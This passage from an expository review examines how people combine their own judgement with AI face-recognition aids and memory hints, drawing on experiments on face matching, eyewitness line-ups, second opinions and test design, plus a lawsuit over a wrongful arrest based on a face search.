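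If errors were independent, ideal fusion with the 92.9%-accurate aid in Experiment 2a would give a d' of 3.39, or about 95.5% correct answers. The volunteers reached 84.0%. Carragher and Hancock have not tested fusion on these data, and they warn that people using such a system would still need a way to flag a gross error. To gain two or three percentage points over the aid alone, an agency would also have to collect a careful answer from a person on every pair.

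### Beyond faces

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

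The outcome depended heavily on which partner was better. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One research team whose work the review describes used the same procedure for several tasks, with these results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
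| classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's habit of discounting advice does them little harm when they are more accurate than the aid.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular procedure will perform. Comparing the person and AI together with whichever scored higher alone is also slightly too strict when their separate scores are close, because the higher score is more likely to include some luck.

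*Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports a suggestion that adjusting an AI's error rates to the user's strengths and weaknesses could also help the two do better together. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers tended to answer "different" when they worked alone, so they might gain most from an aid that is especially good at recognising true matches.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalysed its 74 papers, which report the 106 experiments. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback.

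In experiments that gave people explanations but no feedback, the person and the aid together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In experiments that gave both, the pair did better on average (g = 0.30), but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback directly, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback.

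Bartlett and McCarley's participants had feedback on every trial, 100 practice trials and, in two experiments, a number that indicated when the aid was likely to be wrong. They still did worse than if they had let whichever was more accurate, the person or the aid, make the decisions. Feedback may work better when people can see why the aid failed, which they couldn't here because the task used random dots.

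### The case for keeping a person

When an aid is very accurate, having a person make every final choice will usually lower accuracy. The best reasons to keep a person in that role anyway are that the aid may fail on new images, some errors do more harm than others, and someone has to be responsible for the decision.

Carragher and Hancock's results allow a rough estimate of how much protection a person offers if image quality drops. With the 97.6% aid, people were 14 points less accurate than the aid alone. With the 54.8% aid, they were 19 points more accurate. Suppose an aid is usually as good as the first but becomes as bad as the second on some share x of images, without anyone noticing. Keeping the person then pays if

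x × 18.8 > (1 − x) × 14.1

which requires x to be more than 43%. If a camera produces an occasional bad image, a person who decides every case costs more accuracy than they save. If a new camera makes almost every image bad, the person prevents a disaster. Even these figures flatter the person, because the volunteers judged good photographs throughout, and people also do worse with poor ones.

A person is more useful here for noticing that the aid has gone wrong. Volunteers in Experiment 2b apparently recognised the poor aid without being told its accuracy, and an officer who did the same could have the aid switched off. Trained examiners may also be able to judge images that ordinary reviewers can't. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (2025), examiners and professional teams outperformed untrained people on pairs in which one face wore a mask. The algorithms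 were highly accurate on those pairs too, so an agency shouldn't assume that the software will fail on images that look difficult to people.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily help when one kind of error is worse than the other either, because a good aid may make fewer errors of both kinds. But an agency can accept a match only if the person and the aid both answer "same". With the 97.6% aid and the unaided volunteers of Experiment 1a, this would cut false matches from 2.4% to about 0.3% but reject about 33% of true matches, if their errors were independent. Raising the aid's threshold to reach the same false match rate would reject only about 12% of true matches, if its scores follow the bell curves that signal detection theory assumes.

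So a stricter threshold works better than a human veto for ordinary borderline matches. It does much less against a false match with a very high score, such as one caused by an image too poor to use, and a human veto can help in those cases. Police considering an arrest may reasonably accept losing many leads to get fewer false matches, but a count of right answers would not show that benefit.

Accountability is a reason to keep a person even if none of these calculations supports doing so. An officer can hear a traveller's explanation, ask for another document and justify a refusal to a court. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between people with the aid and people without it. By that comparison, every good aid in Carragher and Hancock's experiments improved people's decisions. But it is fair to hold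 an officer responsible for an error only if they had a real chance of catching it, and the results of Experiment 3 suggest that a wrong label reduces that chance even when the faces are easy to tell apart.

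## Recommendations about what a person remembers

In most of the experiments so far, people judged images they could still see or had seen a few seconds earlier. A witness looking at a police line-up has to compare the faces with a memory of someone they may have seen briefly, days or weeks ago. A checker who disagrees with an aid about two passport photographs can often look at them again, but a witness can't see the crime again.

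New information can also interfere with the witness's memory. If a recommendation draws attention to one face, that face will seem more familiar the next time the witness sees it, and the witness may take that familiarity as a sign that they saw the person at the crime.

An image-recognition aid has no access to a witness's memory. It can compare the faces in a line-up with camera footage of the crime, but if no camera recorded the culprit, it has nothing to compare them with.

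### Hints in a memory test

The closest laboratory equivalent to such an aid is a memory test with hints. People study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and answer "old" or "new" to each. In experiments by Ian Dobbins and his colleagues, the hint "likely old" or "likely new" appears one second before most test words. The hints are simulated, so the researchers decide how often they are right.

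Selmeczy and Dobbins (2012), in *Metacognitive Awareness and Adaptive Recognition Biases*, told students how reliable the hints were and encouraged them to use them. In the first experiment, 34 students learned some words poorly, by checking whether the first and last letters were in alphabetical order, and others well, by judging whether the word was abstract or concrete. The hints were right 75% of the time. In the second, 35 students saw some hints that were right 65% of the time and others that were right 85% of the time, with the percentage shown next to each hint.

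The percentages of correct answers below are calculated from the published averages. The last two columns show how far the criterion moved between "likely old" and "likely new", and how far it should have moved to maximize correct answers, according to the formula used earlier for Fysh and Bindemann's face labels.

| Words | Hint alone | Memory alone | Memory with hint | Gap in criterion | Best gap |
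|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly learned | 75% | 66.5% | 71.5% | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| well learned | 75% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| second experiment | 65% | 72% | 73% | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| second experiment | 85% | 72% | 79% | 0.83 | 2.9 |

Students using hints did better than both their memory alone and the hints alone only when their memory was the more accurate of the two. The one-point gain with the 65% hints could easily be due to chance. When the hints were more accurate, students would have done better by copying them. They responded more to hints when their memory was weak, but never enough. They moved their criterion about half as far as they should have with the 65% hints and less than a third as far with the 85% hints. People who compare faces also respond too little to an aid, and the shortfall grows as the aid improves.

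The hints moved the criterion without making the memory any clearer. Within each kind of hint, students' sensitivity was about the same as without hints. Accuracy still rose because the criterion usually moved in the right direction. Jaeger, Lauris and colleagues (2011), in *The costs and benefits of memory conformity*, give an example of a person with a d' of 1 who, without hints, correctly calls 69% of old words "old" and wrongly calls 31% of new words "old". With hints that are right 75% of the time, the ideal criterion is −1.10 after "likely old" and 1.10 after "likely new". The person then recognises 95% of old words after a right hint and 27% after a wrong one, which averages out at

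0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.78

By the same calculation, the person wrongly calls 22% of new words "old". Accuracy therefore rises from 69% to 78%.

Students gained more from the hints if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on words without hints. In the first experiment, how well confidence indicated accuracy explained an additional 5 to 7% of the variation in accuracy with hints, after allowing for how well each student remembered words without them. This makes sense because people need to know when their memory is weak to decide when to defer to a hint.

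Half of the students learned after each answer whether it was right, but this didn't help them use the hints, even over 800 test words. With only about 17 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a reason for caution about the Berger team's proposal that feedback would help people work better with an aid.

Age may matter less than expected. *They Can Take a Hint* reports that hints that were correct 75% of the time improved older adults' accuracy about as much as young adults', even though the older adults did worse on a test of mental control.

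### Hints from other people

Memory conformity is the tendency to shift one's own memory reports towards someone else's. In a typical experiment, a person takes a memory test with a partner who is secretly working for the researchers and deliberately gives wrong answers. People tend to move towards the partner's answers, especially when the partner sounds confident, whether or not the partner is right.

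Jaeger's team showed that a live partner isn't necessary. They told students that the hints were answers from two earlier students, "Student A" and "Student B", both of whom were invented. The participants didn't know how accurate either one was and received no feedback. In the first experiment, with 21 people, one invented student was right 75% of the time and the other 50%. In the second, with 34 people, the rates were 75% and 25%.

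| Accuracy of invented student | Right answers without hint | Right answers with hint | Gap in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (first experiment) | 71.5% | 76.5% | 0.45 |
| 50% (first experiment) | 71.5% | 72.5% | 0.30 |
| 75% (second experiment) | 71% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 25% (second experiment) | 71% | 68.5% | 0.14 |

The student who was right half the time gave no information, so the gap for that student's hints should have been zero. People still followed them, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.45 was not statistically significant. The student who was right 25% of the time was as informative as the one who was right 75% of the time, because people could have taken the opposite of each hint. Only five of the 34 people showed any sign of doing so. The others followed this student less than the more accurate one but still leaned towards the wrong answers.

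In some trials, people saw the answers of both invented students. The more reliable student was always right in these trials, but the other student still influenced people about as much as when that student's answers were shown alone. Some people had noticed a difference between the two, as 57% in the first experiment and 73% in the second correctly named the more reliable student afterwards.

Following hints from an unknown source can be reasonable. Jaeger and colleagues argue that people mostly use such hints when they are guessing, and call this "low-confidence outsourcing". When people had no hint and little confidence, they were right only 58% of the time. In these cases, following a source that is right 75% of the time would raise their accuracy by 17 percentage points, while following a random source would lower it by only 8. A source that is usually wrong would do more harm, and people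 in these experiments were slow to recognise one.

In all these experiments, the hints either came from fellow students or had no stated source, so the results don't show whether people would treat a hint from software differently. In the face-matching study by Howard's team, labels had almost the same influence whether they came from a person or a computer, but those volunteers could see the faces and didn't have to remember them. Someone with a faint memory might reasonably think that another person who saw the same event is a better source than a program.

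### Trying to ignore a hint

Unlike most users of an aid, a witness should disregard other evidence and report only what they remember. Selmeczy and Dobbins (2017), in *Ignoring Memory Hints*, tested whether people can do this. They had 30 students use hints in some blocks of a word test and ignore them in others, with a reminder on screen throughout. The hints were right 75% of the time.

When students used the hints, they recognised 87% of old words after "likely old" and 60% after "likely new". When they tried to ignore the hints, they recognised 80% and 65%. The gap in criterion (how much evidence they needed to call a word old) between the two hints fell from 1.04 to 0.52, so the instruction to ignore the hints removed only half of their influence.

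In the second experiment, 27 people saw the test word first and the hint afterwards, and had to wait for the hint before responding. The longest delay varied from person to person and averaged about four seconds, by which time most people would normally have answered. Even after the longest delay, they recognised 82% of old words if the hint was "likely old" and 72% if it was "likely new". There was no clear sign that a longer delay made the hint less influential.

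One explanation is that people keep searching their memory until they act, so a decision they haven't yet expressed can still be influenced. The hints may also have been harder to ignore because the researchers sometimes asked people afterwards what the last hint had been, so people had to remember something they were trying to disregard.

In a third experiment, the researchers offered 30 people $5 each per block for ignoring the hints and deducted money in proportion to how much the hints affected their answers. The average effect fell to about three or four points and was no longer statistically significant. But some people seem to have overcorrected by leaning away from the hints, which can hide an influence in the average. People whose answers shifted in one direction on old words tended to shift the same way on new words (a correlation of 0.42), which shouldn't happen if the hints had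 no effect. With 30 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.68. The researchers excluded two people who had covered the hints with their hands.

Hints also affected how sure people were, mainly when they correctly answered "new". In the first experiment, average confidence in those answers was 83% after "likely new" and 77% after "likely old" when people used the hints, and 82% and 79% when they tried to ignore them. Confidence in correct "old" answers didn't change measurably. Selmeczy and Dobbins describe an earlier explanation, that people can sometimes recall studying an old word, which makes the hint irrelevant, but have no such memory of a new one. If the same is true of faces, a witness who says "he isn't here" will be easier to unsettle than one who vividly remembers a face.

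Experiments with visible images gave mixed results on whether people should answer before they see a recommendation. The case for answering first is much stronger when people answer from memory. Asking them to make up their minds silently, or to disregard the recommendation, does not reliably separate what they remember from what they were told. An investigator who wants to know what a person remembers has to get an answer before showing the recommendation.

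### Witnesses who stick to an earlier choice

A recorded first answer creates its own problem, because witnesses tend to repeat it. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) describes a study of "show-ups", in which the witness sees a single suspect. Of the witnesses who identified the suspect, 88% chose the same person again in a later line-up, whether or not their first answer was right.

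Commitment to the earlier choice is only one possible reason a witness might pick the same person again. If the suspect is the only person in both procedures, no other face will be familiar from the first. The witness may also infer that the police suspect this person. In a New York case, a witness looked through police photographs, picked the 31st and later picked the same man from a line-up. The man spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

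A witness can also become less likely to identify the culprit if the line-up includes an innocent person the witness has seen before. In an experiment by Hinz and Pezdek, 76% of witnesses identified the culprit when all the other faces in the line-up were new, compared with 42% when one of the innocent faces had appeared in an earlier line-up.

Lin and colleagues showed people the same line-up twice so that all the faces would be equally familiar. In two experiments, 591 and 883 people completed all the sessions, which were up to five days apart. People still showed signs of commitment and misplaced familiarity, but when they were highly confident, they were usually right both times.

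Once a witness has looked through the candidate list from a face search, a later line-up that includes the top candidate can no longer test only what the witness remembers from the crime. Finding the suspect through a face search creates another difficulty, because an innocent person found this way will probably look more like the culprit than one whom the police suspect for some other reason.

### Witnesses who accept a choice they did not make

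Witnesses may stick to an earlier choice, but they don't always remember what it was. *'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes a 2013 field study in which two researchers posing as tourists talked to pedestrians in a European city. Each pedestrian then had to pick the two "tourists" from separate sets of photographs and explain each choice. For the second explanation, the researchers showed a photograph the pedestrian had not picked.

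At the time, 68.3% of the pedestrians did not say that the face had changed, and 39.8% still didn't mention it in a questionnaire afterwards. (The 2014 paper later gives rates of 31.7 to 60.2%, which are the shares who noticed.) This failure is called choice blindness. People who had picked the right person were more likely to report the swap, at least by the end. Everyone had to pick someone, so some of those who missed the swap may have been guessing.

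Sagana and colleagues then ran laboratory experiments in which people watched films of minor crimes and picked faces from photographs. When the swapped photograph appeared straight away, 32 to 35% of people said nothing at the time, but no more than 6% still had not reported it afterwards. After a 48-hour delay, the figures were 68% and 39%, almost the same as on the street.

The difference between the immediate and later reports suggests that many people noticed a swap but didn't speak up. The questionnaire may also have prompted some of the later reports, because it described such a trick and asked whether people thought it had happened. But keeping quiet can do as much harm as failing to notice. In one British case, a witness said "I think it's number six", and the officer wrote down "number seven", the suspect. The officer read the statement back, and neither the witness nor the solicitor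 present objected. The solicitor spotted the error on the tapes two years later.

Witnesses may be committed to whatever they believe they chose, which would reconcile these results with the evidence on commitment. If so, a screen that displayed the wrong first answer could lead a witness to identify a different person. A system that asks for two answers should therefore log the first one automatically, with the time and the photograph, instead of relying on an officer's notes or the witness's memory.

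### When someone confirms the choice

Witnesses also become more confident if they learn that they picked the suspect. Lin and colleagues cite several studies of this effect, including one by Wells and Bradfield from 1998. An officer who says "good, that's the man we had in mind" tells the witness nothing about the crime, but the witness may later sound much surer in court.

A recommendation that agrees with the witness would work in the same way. Hua's volunteers also became more confident when the aid agreed with them, often with good reason. This is a problem with witnesses because other people treat their confidence as a measure of how good their memory is. If a jury hears that the software found a match and that the witness is certain, it may count the match twice.

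An invented example shows how much hearing about a face-search match can weaken a witness's identification as evidence. Suppose the search makes the odds 9 to 1 that the police have the right person. A witness who doesn't know about the search would pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent one 15% of the time. If the search and the witness make errors independently, the witness's choice of the suspect multiplies the odds by 4 (60/15), to 36 to 1. A witness who has heard about the match might pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time but an innocent one 60% of the time. This witness would identify more culprits, but choosing the suspect would multiply the odds by only 1.33 (80/60), to 12 to 1.

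Police should record both the witness's choice and their confidence in it before anyone mentions the search result. High confidence is a useful sign of accuracy only when the test is unbiased.

### Witnesses compared with software

Researchers have also compared witnesses with FaceNet, a freely available face-recognition network from Google. They showed 237 people six surveillance videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings. After each video, people spent about 75 seconds on an unrelated task and then saw a line-up of six photographs that included either the culprit or an innocent person with a similar face. FaceNet compared frames from the same videos with the same photographs.

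The last column below assumes that the suspect is guilty in half of the line-ups.

| | Picked the culprit | Picked the innocent suspect | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses, clear video | 34% | 15% | 69% |
| Witnesses, unclear video | 24% | 28% | 46% |
| FaceNet, clear video | 43% | 11% | 80% |
| FaceNet, unclear video | 39% | 15% | 72% |

FaceNet was more accurate than the witnesses overall, and its advantage was largest with unclear videos. When witnesses had seen an unclear video, their identifications were no better than chance at showing that the suspect was guilty.

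The comparison favored FaceNet, which had the video frames available while it processed the photographs, whereas the witnesses had only their memories. To find out how much of the difference came from memory, the researchers would need another group who could look at the video during the line-up. FaceNet did not outperform the witnesses on the videos of Hispanic culprits, but with only two videos for each ethnic group, the experiment can't separate the effect of ethnicity from that of a particular camera angle.

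FaceNet's strongest matches were all correct, and witnesses' more confident choices were generally more accurate. The researchers suggest that police might prioritize such matches if other studies confirm the result. But the software's results came from many frames of only six videos, and frames from one video resemble each other. Perfect accuracy among the strongest matches may therefore reflect a few good views of one or two faces. The result also applies only to line-ups of six, not to searches of millions of photographs.

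The experiment tested the witnesses and the software only separately. In a real case, their errors might overlap less than they did in the experiment, because a witness and a camera have different views of the scene. The witness may also know something that the software can't work out from the images, such as which person in the footage took the wallet.

### Line-ups assembled by software

Software can also influence a witness without recommending anyone, by choosing the line-up's "fillers", the people police know to be innocent. Fillers should match the witness's description so that the suspect doesn't stand out, but if they look too much like the suspect, even a witness with a good memory will struggle to tell them apart.

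*Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Bristol, compared line-up fillers chosen with the help of software with those chosen by people. Its 3,000 participants watched a film of a staged crime and then looked for the culprit in a line-up with fillers of high, medium or low similarity to the suspect.

With either method, people identified the culprit more often when the fillers were less similar to the suspect. But at every level of similarity, people made more false identifications with the software-assisted line-ups and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The thesis concludes that the software's similarity scores need to be closer to people's judgements. That fits the earlier finding by Mueller's team that people's ratings of how alike two faces looked agreed only moderately with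 a network's scores. A filler that the software scores as quite different from the suspect may still look similar to a witness.

### Advice to the person who judges the witness

*Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?* (Kelso, Grabman and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid that advised people judging a witness's choice, rather than the witness. The 1,010 participants saw a witness's choice from a line-up with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm certain", and a reason. They then rated how likely the choice was to be right.

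People tend to give less credit to a confident witness who mentions a feature ("I remember his eyes") than to one who simply reports recognition ("I remember him"). Participants without an aid showed this bias. The other participants saw an AI system's estimate of how likely the witness was to be right, presented alone, with a graphical explanation, or in a "cognitive forcing" design meant to make them think harder.

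The estimates removed the bias only among participants who rated the AI as very useful. This doesn't prove that persuading people that an aid is useful would remove their bias. The researchers did not vary how useful people found the aid, and those who already agreed with its estimates may have rated it more highly for that reason. The estimates ranged only from 63% to 86%, so participants never saw one that cast serious doubt on a witness.

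A second experiment in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (Kelso, 2024) tested whether people could tell right identifications from wrong ones, which is a separate question from whether a bias can be removed. People could do this to some extent without help. The AI made them better at it when the witness had mentioned a feature or reported recognition, but it made no difference when the witness had said that the face seemed familiar.

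Neither experiment shows how a witness would respond to advice. The participants had no memory of the crime, and the aid's advice was about someone else's identification. Their position was much like that of a detective or juror, who ought to weigh all the evidence. A witness should add a new piece of evidence, so an aid that improves a detective's judgement could still ruin a witness's identification.

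### An experiment on advice to witnesses

Kelso and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no other research on AI assistance and eyewitness line-up identifications. An experiment to test how a recommendation affects witnesses would have to show it to people after they had made a first choice from memory. Volunteers in the study by Naser's team also searched for faces from memory, but they saw the software's ranked list before they answered and could call up the target again.

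In a suitable experiment, people would watch a film of a crime and return a few days later to see a line-up with or without the culprit. They would pick someone or answer "not there", and rate their confidence. Two groups would then see a recommendation, which would be right for half of the people and wrong for the other half, and answer again. One group would read that it came from face-recognition software and the other that it came from another witness. A third group would answer twice without a recommendation, because people sometimes change their minds anyway.

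The researchers would also need to test whether the recommendation had changed people's memories or only their answers. They could bring everyone back a week later, explain that the recommendation had been chosen at random, and show the line-up again. If people still favoured the recommended face, the recommendation would still be influencing them after they had learned it was random. But some might be repeating their second answer, so one group should see the recommendation without giving a second answer. Another group should see one face highlighted with no recommendation, to measure how much of the effect comes from extra attention to that face.

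Such an experiment would have to be large, because each person can judge only one crime, or at most a few. If half of the first choices are right and half of the recommendations are wrong, only about a quarter of people will choose correctly and then see a wrong recommendation. If about 40% of those people switch, the researchers would need about 370 of them to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, and so nearly 1,500 people for each source they want to test. About a quarter of the people whom Lin's team recruited did not complete every session. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 2,000 people for each source.

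## Setting up and testing a checking procedure

An organisation cannot copy a checking procedure directly from a laboratory, because its costs, images and staff will differ from the laboratory's. But the decisions involved in setting up a procedure come in much the same order everywhere, since each depends on earlier ones.

1. Put a price on each error. A border agency might decide that letting in one impostor is as bad as sending 500 genuine travellers to a further check. Without a figure like this, nobody can choose a threshold or tell whether a cautious checker is doing a good job.
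2. Measure the aid and the staff separately, on images from the cameras or scanners they will use, and count the two kinds of error separately. Rare errors take large samples. If an aid makes no false match in 3,000 pairs of different people, its true false match rate could still be as high as 0.1%.
3. Decide what the person is for. They can make every final choice, review only some cases, or give an independent answer that a formula combines with the aid's score. If the aid turned out much more accurate than the staff in step 2, letting a person decide every case will probably make the results worse.
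4. Record a first answer, at least for a sample of cases. Answering first often does little for accuracy, but it is the only direct way to find out which answers the aid changed.
5. Write down what happens when the person and the aid disagree, before anyone has a queue to clear.
6. Test the procedure with cases whose answers are known, including some that the aid gets wrong.
7. Review the results at fixed intervals, and again after any change of software or camera. The reviewer should look at switch rates for right and wrong recommendations, not at how often people agree with the aid.

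### A border gate and a police search

Suppose a country buys one face-recognition aid for both its airport gates and its police. The error rates here are invented. Of every 100,000 travellers at the gates, ten are impostors. The aid refuses 1% of genuine travellers and accepts 2% of impostors, who tend to borrow passports from people who look like them. Officers judge 80% of face pairs correctly, whether the pair shows the same person or two different people. The errors of the aid and of each officer are independent.

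The gates therefore refuse about 1,000 genuine travellers and nearly all the impostors. The table compares four arrangements. A "further check" means a new photograph, some questions and a second document.

| Who decides | Impostors let in, of 10 | Genuine travellers sent to a further check |
|---|---|---|
| an officer compares every traveller, without the aid | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| the gate, but one officer can overrule a refusal | 2.2 | 200 |
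| the gate, unless two officers separately overrule a refusal | 0.6 | 360 |
| the gate, and nobody can overrule a refusal by eye | 0.2 | 1,000 |

A single officer who can overrule the gate spares 800 genuine travellers a further check but lets in two impostors whom the gate had caught. Requiring two officers adds 160 checks and keeps out 1.6 more impostors, or about 100 checks per impostor. Removing the power to overrule adds another 640 checks and keeps out only 0.4 more, or about 1,600 checks per impostor. Step 1 set 500 as the most checks the agency would accept per impostor, so it should require two officers.

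There is also enough staff time for two officers to check the refused travellers. Hua and colleagues mention target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. At one minute per comparison, two officers would spend about 34 hours on the refused travellers, while one officer would need about 1,670 hours to compare all 100,000 travellers.

The police use the same software to search a million photographs. Suppose that, at the threshold used at the gate, the software accepts one random stranger in 10,000. That rate is low enough when each traveller is compared with only one photograph, but a police search would return about 100 strangers. The police therefore ask for the eight most similar faces, whatever their scores.

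Suppose that in 100 searches, the offender is in the database in 50 and on the list in 45. A reviewer picks the right face from 27 of those 45 lists and a wrong face from 7. The reviewer also picks someone from 22 of the 55 lists without the offender. This gives 56 leads, of which 27 (48%) are right. The police could have a second reviewer work separately and pursue only the faces that both pick. If the second reviewer also finds the right face 60% of the time and picks the same wrong face 15% of the time, about 16 right leads and 4 wrong ones remain.

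At the gate, two people have to agree before anyone overrules the aid, whereas in the search, two people have to agree before anyone acts on its suggestion. The rules differ because mistakes have different consequences and staff have different options. A wrong refusal at the gate delays a traveller by some minutes, and staff can take another photograph. In a search, the offender may not be in the database, and a wrong answer can put someone in jail, so even a lead that is right four times in five is a poor reason to arrest someone, though it is a good reason to investigate them.

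### How many errors a test needs

Hua's volunteers all saw the same six wrong recommendations, so their results are a poor guide to how people would respond to other errors by the aid. A tester needs many different errors, which are hard to collect from an accurate aid because it makes few.

To measure how often people give up a right answer, the tester can use only the cases in which the first answer is right and the recommendation is wrong. The number of such disagreements needed is

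n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected switch rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If nobody knows what to expect, p = 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest n. The table assumes that the aid is wrong in one case in 100, and that people's first answers are right on 80% of those cases.

| Margin of error | Disagreements | Cases the aid gets wrong | Ordinary cases that contain them |
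|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 24 | 30 | 3,000 |
| ±15 points | 43 | 54 | 5,400 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 120 | 12,000 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 480 | 48,000 |

If people find the aid's errors as hard as Hua's volunteers did, and are right on only 45% of them, a margin of 10 points requires about 213 errors, and finding that many requires about 21,300 ordinary cases.

Staff need to judge only some of these. The tester can run the aid on an archive of 12,000 pairs with known answers, collect the 120 or so it gets wrong, and mix them with pairs it gets right. If the aid is wrong on one in ten of the mixed pairs, the test has about 1,200 pairs, or 60 for each of 20 staff.

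A test with many errors may make people warier than they are at work. To avoid this, the tester can add the known errors to routine work at a rate of one in 100 cases. Twenty people handling 30 cases a day each would complete 12,000 in 20 working days. A supervisor must intercept every planted case before anyone acts on it.

One person's responses also tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one checker tell the tester less than one answer from each of ten checkers. The usual correction is to multiply the number of disagreements by

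1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of disagreements per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the 96 disagreements become about 134.

A test of this size can assess the team but not its individual members. Six errors per person are far too few to identify a careless checker, and even someone who resists all 30 wrong recommendations in a test could have a true switch rate of almost 10%. Checking whether a change has worked also takes more cases. If new training cuts the switch rate for wrong recommendations from 40% to 25%, the tester needs about 150 disagreements before the training and 150 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

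### Second opinions, warnings and feedback

An organisation that finds people rely too much on the aid may want to add a safeguard. The obvious one is to ask a colleague for a second opinion, but the best experiments on this used text rather than images. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw a real model's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion.

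In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, those who always saw a second opinion followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. In the first experiment, they also took longer and felt more confident when they were right. In the second, it made little difference whether the opinion supposedly came from a person or from another model. Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that the second opinion often contradicted the model when the model was right.

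In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could choose to ask for a second opinion. The overall pattern was similar, but without the loss of time. Those who asked at least once over-relied less and did not under-rely more, but only if the second opinions agreed with the model fairly often. This result is less certain than the others because these participants had chosen to ask. The researchers compared them with similar people in the control group, but such a comparison can miss differences between the groups.

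Tsuchiya and Baba ran an experiment using written profiles rather than images, and found that having several AI advisers helped people a little. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five advisers were no better than three. When the advisers nearly all agreed, people over-relied on them. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to agree, but wide disagreement confused people.

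Each adviser was right 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so people with five advisers did not use all the information available to them. The real advantage was smaller because all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases. An organisation with several algorithms might do better to combine their answers itself and show one recommendation. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which averages and majority votes usually did better than people choosing among opinions themselves.

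In a blind second review, the second person judges the images without knowing what the first person or the aid answered. The evidence for it is indirect. Some comes from a face-matching study by Howard's team, in which a "same" label raised the share of mismatched pairs that volunteers accepted as the same person from about 20% to 25%. If a colleague's verdict affects a second reviewer in the same way, both reviewers would accept about 5% of such pairs when the second knows the first's answer and about 4% when the review is blind. The gain is small, but it could be larger if a senior colleague has more influence than an anonymous label.

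Two blind reviewers can also make the same mistake. On the hardest pairs in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people were right about 45% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong on about 30% of such pairs even if neither influenced the other. Another benefit of blind review is that the organisation can count how often its reviewers disagree. If the second reviewer has seen the first answer, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

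Researchers have tried warning people who compare pairs of faces, without much success. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's study accepted many wrong labels even after a warning. The study had no group that checked the face pairs without a warning, so the warning may have helped a little.

In Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, feedback did not raise people's performance to the aid's level. Feedback may work better with faces or scans, and a test with planted errors can provide it with little extra work. Training people to match faces seems to achieve little. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which training people to understand a model's behaviour reduced inappropriate reliance, but they note that some of these programmes worked only for certain people.

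### When a search result becomes an arrest

The police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, have a written rule that face-search results are only investigative leads. In August 2024, deputies arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, for trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. The account that follows comes from his side, and no court has ruled on it yet.

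Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes how an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage instead of taking a copy. A search with these grainy pictures returned Dillon, and the police report treated the result as a match with 93% confidence, although a similarity score is not a probability.

Police then showed a witness a set of photographs that included Dillon. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the witness had not seen the crime. The investigator had other evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the man involved. The restaurant's manager had recognised the man as a regular customer, and licence-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the area. The man had also collected food ordered in advance, but Dillon's lawyers believe that police never asked for the order records. Prosecutors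 dropped the charges after Dillon's attorney showed that Dillon had been at work that day.

The lawyers argue that when software has identified the suspect, a witness who picks him from a line-up merely repeats the software's error. The software chose him because he looks like the offender, while police chose the other faces because they look like him, so he will usually be the closest match to the offender. This argument is slightly overstated, because a witness with a good memory can still reject a lookalike, but picking the suspect adds little evidence that he is the offender.

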